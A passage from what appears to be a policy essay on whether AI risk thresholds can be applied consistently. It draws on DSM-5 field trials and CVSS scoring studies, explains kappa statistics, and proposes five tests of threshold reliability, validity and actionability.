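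The low score for depression drew criticism because the diagnosis is so common. Its criteria had hardly changed since the fourth edition. *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, written for Psychiatric News by two leaders of the project, explains that the earlier trials had used carefully screened patients and specially trained clinicians. The same criteria can therefore look more or less reliable depending on who applies them and to whom. An AI threshold would probably also do best in a trial if its writers applied it.

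The association revised or dropped all three diagnoses in the lowest-scoring group, according to Psychiatric News. Fox News' *two proposed changes dropped from psychiatric guide* reported that the association put mixed anxiety and depression in a part of the manual for ideas that need more evidence. It kept major depression and generalised anxiety disorder, which had scored only 0.28 and 0.20, but conceded that this was a concern for clinical decisions.

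Critics also disputed the trial's pass marks. The planners were prepared to accept a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, which psychiatric researchers had traditionally called poor, and pointed to other branches of medicine where agreement was no better. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter whose authors included two people who had run the field trial for the third edition, objected that the earlier trial had reached 0.66 overall. But because the planners had published their standard in advance, critics could challenge it before anyone knew which diagnoses would meet it.

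Some disagreement in such trials comes from the patients, who may tell two clinicians different things. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, removed this source of disagreement by using written cases. They recruited 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, gave most of them two of nine cases, and asked them to choose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55 per cent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with many assessors. Doctors with 15 years' experience agreed no more than those with less than five. So AI assessors given the same evidence might still disagree a great deal.

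### One software flaw, 196 scorers

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is closer to the sort of procedure people want for AI. A security analyst chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether the attacker needs a password, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. The top two bands are "High" and "Critical", as in OpenAI's framework.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each from a set of eight, most of them of common types. One flaw lets an attacker plant malicious code on a website, which then runs on the computer of anyone who visits. In the official examples, this attack requires "user interaction" because the victim has to open the page, but only 58 per cent of participants agreed. They also split roughly 60 to 40 on "scope", which records whether the damage can spread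 beyond the flawed component, for every flaw the researchers examined on that metric.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally scored, using the same descriptions. Of these participants, 68 per cent changed at least one severity rating, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43 per cent) changed. Years of experience made no difference to how often people chose the official answers. Those who used the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent had never read them.

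Anterola and colleagues consider agreement on something measured a stronger basis for a shared AI threshold than agreement on vague phrasing. That is reasonable, but the CVSS results show that a formula doesn't produce agreement if people still have to judge what to put into it. One participant chose an arbitrary value for one metric to get the "Low" score that seemed right. A developer could choose values in the same way to keep its model below a threshold.

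Version 4.0 of CVSS has since replaced scope with separate ratings for the attacked system and any others affected, and divided user interaction into passive and active, according to the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software. Visiting an infected page would presumably be passive, which may settle that argument. A post on Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists inconsistent scoring as a reason for dropping scope. These changes don't show that analysts now agree more often, and someone would have to repeat the study with version 4.0 to find out.

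### Why 90 per cent agreement can be poor

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each judge the same 20 models. Both say "not crossed" for 17 and "crossed" for one. They disagree about the other two, each saying "crossed" for a different one. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent.

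Each assessor said "crossed" for two models, or 10 per cent. If they had given out those verdicts at random, both would have said "crossed" 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "not crossed" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82 per cent, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The lower figure is a better guide for someone who has to act on a crossing. When one of these assessors says "crossed", the other agrees only half the time. Raw agreement hides this because most of it comes from the 17 models that neither assessor thought dangerous. The same 90 per cent can mean very different things:

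| Both "not crossed" | Both "crossed" | One each way | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the assessors never agree on a single crossing, and kappa is slightly worse than chance.

Rare crossings also make kappa unstable. In the worked example, if one assessor changes one verdict so that both judge two models "crossed", kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.77. If one assessor instead changes the only shared "crossed" to "not crossed", kappa falls to −0.07. The DSM researchers calculated that for a disorder affecting 5 per cent of patients, a simple random sample would need 560 people to estimate kappa with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.1, which is far more than the number of leading AI models.

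They got round this by recruiting more patients likely to have the rarer disorders, then weighting the results to match the clinic's usual mix. A study of AI thresholds could likewise include extra cases near the threshold. Including only obvious cases would make the threshold look more reliable than it is.

The choice of statistic can also change the conclusion. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which penalises disagreement less when the two answers are adjacent on a scale. For one flaw, about 60 per cent of analysts chose one value and nearly 30 per cent chose the next, which gave a coefficient of 0.75, or moderate agreement. For another, a 70 to 30 split between values two places apart gave 0.33, or poor agreement. For AI thresholds, it makes sense to treat a dispute between "High" and "Critical" as milder than one between "Critical" and no crossing. But researchers should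 decide this before seeing the data, or they could choose whichever statistic produces the result they want.

### Five tests for AI thresholds

No comparable study of AI thresholds seems to be well known, although a developer or institute may have done one privately. The nearest published work grades the text of policies. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 25 per cent for outside validation of its risk models, because an internal group approves them. That score doesn't show whether two people would apply OpenAI's thresholds the same way.

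Five tests would cover the main ways in which a shared threshold can fail.

| Test | Property it checks | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judging of identical evidence | clarity and consistency | yes, using published system cards |
| One model, several teams and harnesses | consistency of the measurements | yes, with a downloadable model |
| Old evidence under old and new wording | clarity after a revision | yes, in a rough form |
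| Safeguard exercises | actionability | yes |
| Predicting independent results | validity | in cybersecurity, but not yet in biology |

The sizes and pass marks suggested below are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones, as long as they do so before seeing any results.

### Identical evidence, judged blind

The first test could include thirty people, with ten each from developers, from regulators and government institutes, and from companies that deploy models. They should make or use such verdicts in their normal work and receive no special training, because the DSM trials suggest that training would inflate the result.

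The study would use 40 evidence files, each containing the wording of one threshold and a description of one model's test scores, token budgets, harnesses and any trials with people. Each participant, working alone, would judge 12 files, giving nine judgements per file, three from each group.

For each file, participants would first estimate the chance that the model had crossed the threshold, then give a verdict of "crossed", "not crossed" or "undecided". Comparing the estimates with the verdicts would separate differences in caution from disagreements about the evidence or the wording. Participants would also write down who they assumed the "novice" was and which baseline they used.

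"Undecided" needs to be an acceptable verdict on a model. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trial results, reports that two earlier psychiatrists introduced an "undiagnosed" category so that doctors would re-examine unclear cases instead of guessing. An undecided verdict could prompt more testing in the same way.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see only the published wording, and the rest would also get definitions of the novice, the baseline and "significant". If the definitions greatly improve agreement, the threshold needs better wording. If they make little difference, the disagreement comes mainly from how people weigh the evidence, and rewriting the policy would waste effort.

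Removing the model's name would not keep participants blind, because anyone who follows the field would recognise six completed runs out of ten in the UK institute's network attack as Mythos Preview's result. Some of the files should therefore combine results from several models or be fictional, like seven of the nine cases that Boberg and colleagues used. About half of all the files should describe models near the threshold, where verdicts are most likely to differ.

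The pass mark could be a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's own conventions. This is demanding, since only three of the 23 DSM diagnoses scored that high on kappa. A demanding mark makes sense for AI thresholds because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a clinician can often revise a diagnosis at the next appointment. The three groups' average estimates should also be within 10 percentage points of each other, so that a threshold doesn't pass when regulators consistently see more danger than developers.

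AI thresholds might well fail on the first attempt. If they did, the participants' notes would show which words and types of evidence had caused them to disagree.

### One model, several teams

Four teams could separately test one fixed version of a model to find out whether they produce the same evidence, which judging identical files cannot show. The teams could be, for example, two government institutes, a private evaluator and the model's developer. Each would run the same simulated network attack with three harnesses: a plain one, the one the developer recommends and the strongest one available. With 25 runs for each combination of team and harness, there would be 300 runs, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI gave a price of $46 for such a run with the downloadable model GLM-5.2, which would bring the total to $13,800.

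The results would show how much of the variation comes from each source. For a team's average score,

variance = team + harness + team-and-harness combination + (run-to-run variance ÷ number of runs)

The third term covers the possibility that one team gets more out of a particular harness than the others do. In an invented example, the variances in the number of completed steps are 1 for the team, 9 for the harness, 2 for the combination and 36 from run to run. In a single run, chance accounts for 36 of the total 48, or three-quarters. In an average of ten runs, chance contributes only 3.6 of 15.6, while the harness contributes 9, more than half. Adding still more runs would hardly reduce the differences between teams, so they would need to agree on a harness.

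Estimates from four teams and three harnesses would be rough, so the pass mark should be based on the teams' verdicts. Researchers could repeatedly draw batches of the agreed size from each team's runs and apply the threshold's rule to each batch. The test would succeed if two teams reached opposite verdicts in at most 5 per cent of the draws and were undecided in at most 30 per cent. Without the limit on undecided verdicts, teams could pass by never deciding.

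Kimi K3 would be a good model to start with because anyone can download it and its single completion in ten runs puts it near the line that Anterola and colleagues propose. The teams should also test a much weaker model and a much stronger one, because a threshold that fails only for models at the line is still useful for most other models.

### The same evidence under two wordings

When a developer rewords a threshold and calls the change a clarification, outside assessors could check by judging old evidence again under the new wording. Researchers have made similar comparisons when revising the DSM. They ran the field trials for its fourth edition mainly to see how many patients would have each disorder under different sets of criteria. In the trials for the fifth edition, they could compare the old and new criteria for autism. At one centre, the share of patients with the diagnosis barely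 changed, from 23 to 24 per cent. At the other, it fell from 26 to 19 per cent, but the researchers found that the fall was offset by patients moving into a new diagnosis for problems with social communication. This meant they could tell families how many patients the new wording affected and which diagnosis those patients had moved to.

For AI, 40 assessors from outside the company could each judge the same 20 files twice, a month apart. Half would use the old wording once and the new wording once, in random order. The rest would use the old wording both times. This second group is essential because the CVSS analysts changed 43 per cent of their ratings even though the wording stayed the same. If verdicts change in 35 per cent of cases in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the new wording accounts for about 15 of the 35 percentage points.

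A revision could count as a clarification if that difference were at most 10 points and the extra changes did not mostly go in one direction. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 would be an obvious first case to test. Published system cards contain enough information for a rough version of this test, although the verdicts might differ if assessors also saw the confidential evidence.

### From a verdict to a safeguard

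In each exercise, hospitals, banks and cloud resellers would receive a mock announcement that a model they use had crossed a threshold, in the form a developer normally publishes. Some would get only the verdict and the system card. Others would also get the release condition, a list of measures and a deadline. Observers would record what each organisation did and how long it took, then compare the results with a list of necessary safeguards that developers and regulators had agreed on beforehand.

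The observers should test the safeguards instead of asking whether they are on. They can do this by sending a harmless request that the filters ought to block through every route people use to reach the model. This test would have revealed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms in an afternoon.

For hospitals, the pass mark might be that at least 90 per cent put every measure on the list into effect within 72 hours. If ten out of ten succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 69 per cent, using the same 95 per cent interval as for the network attack earlier. Ruling out a rate below 90 per cent takes at least 36 hospitals, all of them succeeding. But even an exercise with five hospitals could show that nobody understood the announcement, or that two hospitals had no one available to act on it.

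Regulators could begin without a new law or access to any model. They could start with organisations that volunteer, though volunteers are probably better prepared than most.

### Whether a verdict predicts anything

Assessors can agree on a category that predicts little. One abandoned proposal for the DSM, attenuated psychosis syndrome, was meant to identify young people at risk of psychosis. According to Scientific American's *APA Announces New Changes to Drafts of the DSM-5*, research showed that two-thirds of the children who qualified never developed psychosis.

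To check verdicts on a cyber threshold, researchers could test ten models judged to have crossed it and ten judged not to have, without knowing which were which. They would turn off every model's filters and use software flaws disclosed after the verdicts, so that the developers could not have relied on the same tasks. Comparing each model judged above the threshold with each one judged below it gives 100 pairs. If the verdicts were worthless, the model judged above would do better in about 50 of them. The pass mark could be 80 pairs.

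The verdicts should also predict the results better than a general measure of ability does, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so a "crossed" verdict would probably also predict better performance on unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry. A separate cyber threshold is worth the effort only if it adds information that the general score lacks.

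Actual harm would be a more relevant measure than test results, but it is harder to interpret. If a developer correctly finds that a model is dangerous and then safeguards it well, few people will manage to misuse it, and the finding will look like a false alarm. This is a good reason to measure ability first.

Biology also has too few models to compare, because precautionary verdicts leave few leading models below the lower threshold. Researchers would need to run new laboratory trials with novices, larger than the 153-person trial.

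### Secrecy, gaming and the case for loose categories

Developers should not give some evidence about weapons to 30 people from different organisations. A file can report that experts found four critical errors in a protocol without including the protocol, but an assessor may need to read the protocol to judge whether those errors matter. If developers remove the details that assessors would disagree about, the study will overstate how well assessors agree. A small group with security clearance could judge both the full and the edited files in a secure room, which would show how much the editing changed their verdicts. The safeguard exercises need no sensitive evidence.

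Another objection is that developers and regulators could game a test of thresholds. If they want a high score for agreement, they could choose a threshold that is easy to apply, such as an amount of training compute, even if it tracks danger badly. Developers could also learn what kind of file usually gets a "not crossed" verdict and write their system cards accordingly. An independent body should therefore select the files, keep some of them secret and replace them between rounds. Testing whether verdicts predict anything would also expose thresholds that are easy to agree on but don't identify dangerous models. These measures would make gaming harder but wouldn't prevent it, and they would add to the cost.

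The best objection is that people may not need to agree on a category if they protect the public in the same way. The Berkeley museum's collectors and scientists, for example, worked together without a shared purpose. Psychiatrists still diagnose depression, even though their agreement on the diagnosis is low (a kappa of 0.28). In the CVSS survey, 85 per cent of users thought the system inconsistent, but 80 per cent still found it useful. If two institutes disagree about whether a model is "High" but both require the same filters and customer checks, the disagreement may harm nobody.

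The exercises would test this view fairly. If organisations consistently used the same adequate safeguards despite different verdicts, there would be little reason to spend years negotiating a common definition for deployers. But fines for crossing a threshold would still require consistent verdicts, as would a regulator's count of dangerous models. Matching safeguards may also be temporary. Developers can easily keep up precautions that cost them little, but they might not withhold a profitable model for six months because of a verdict.
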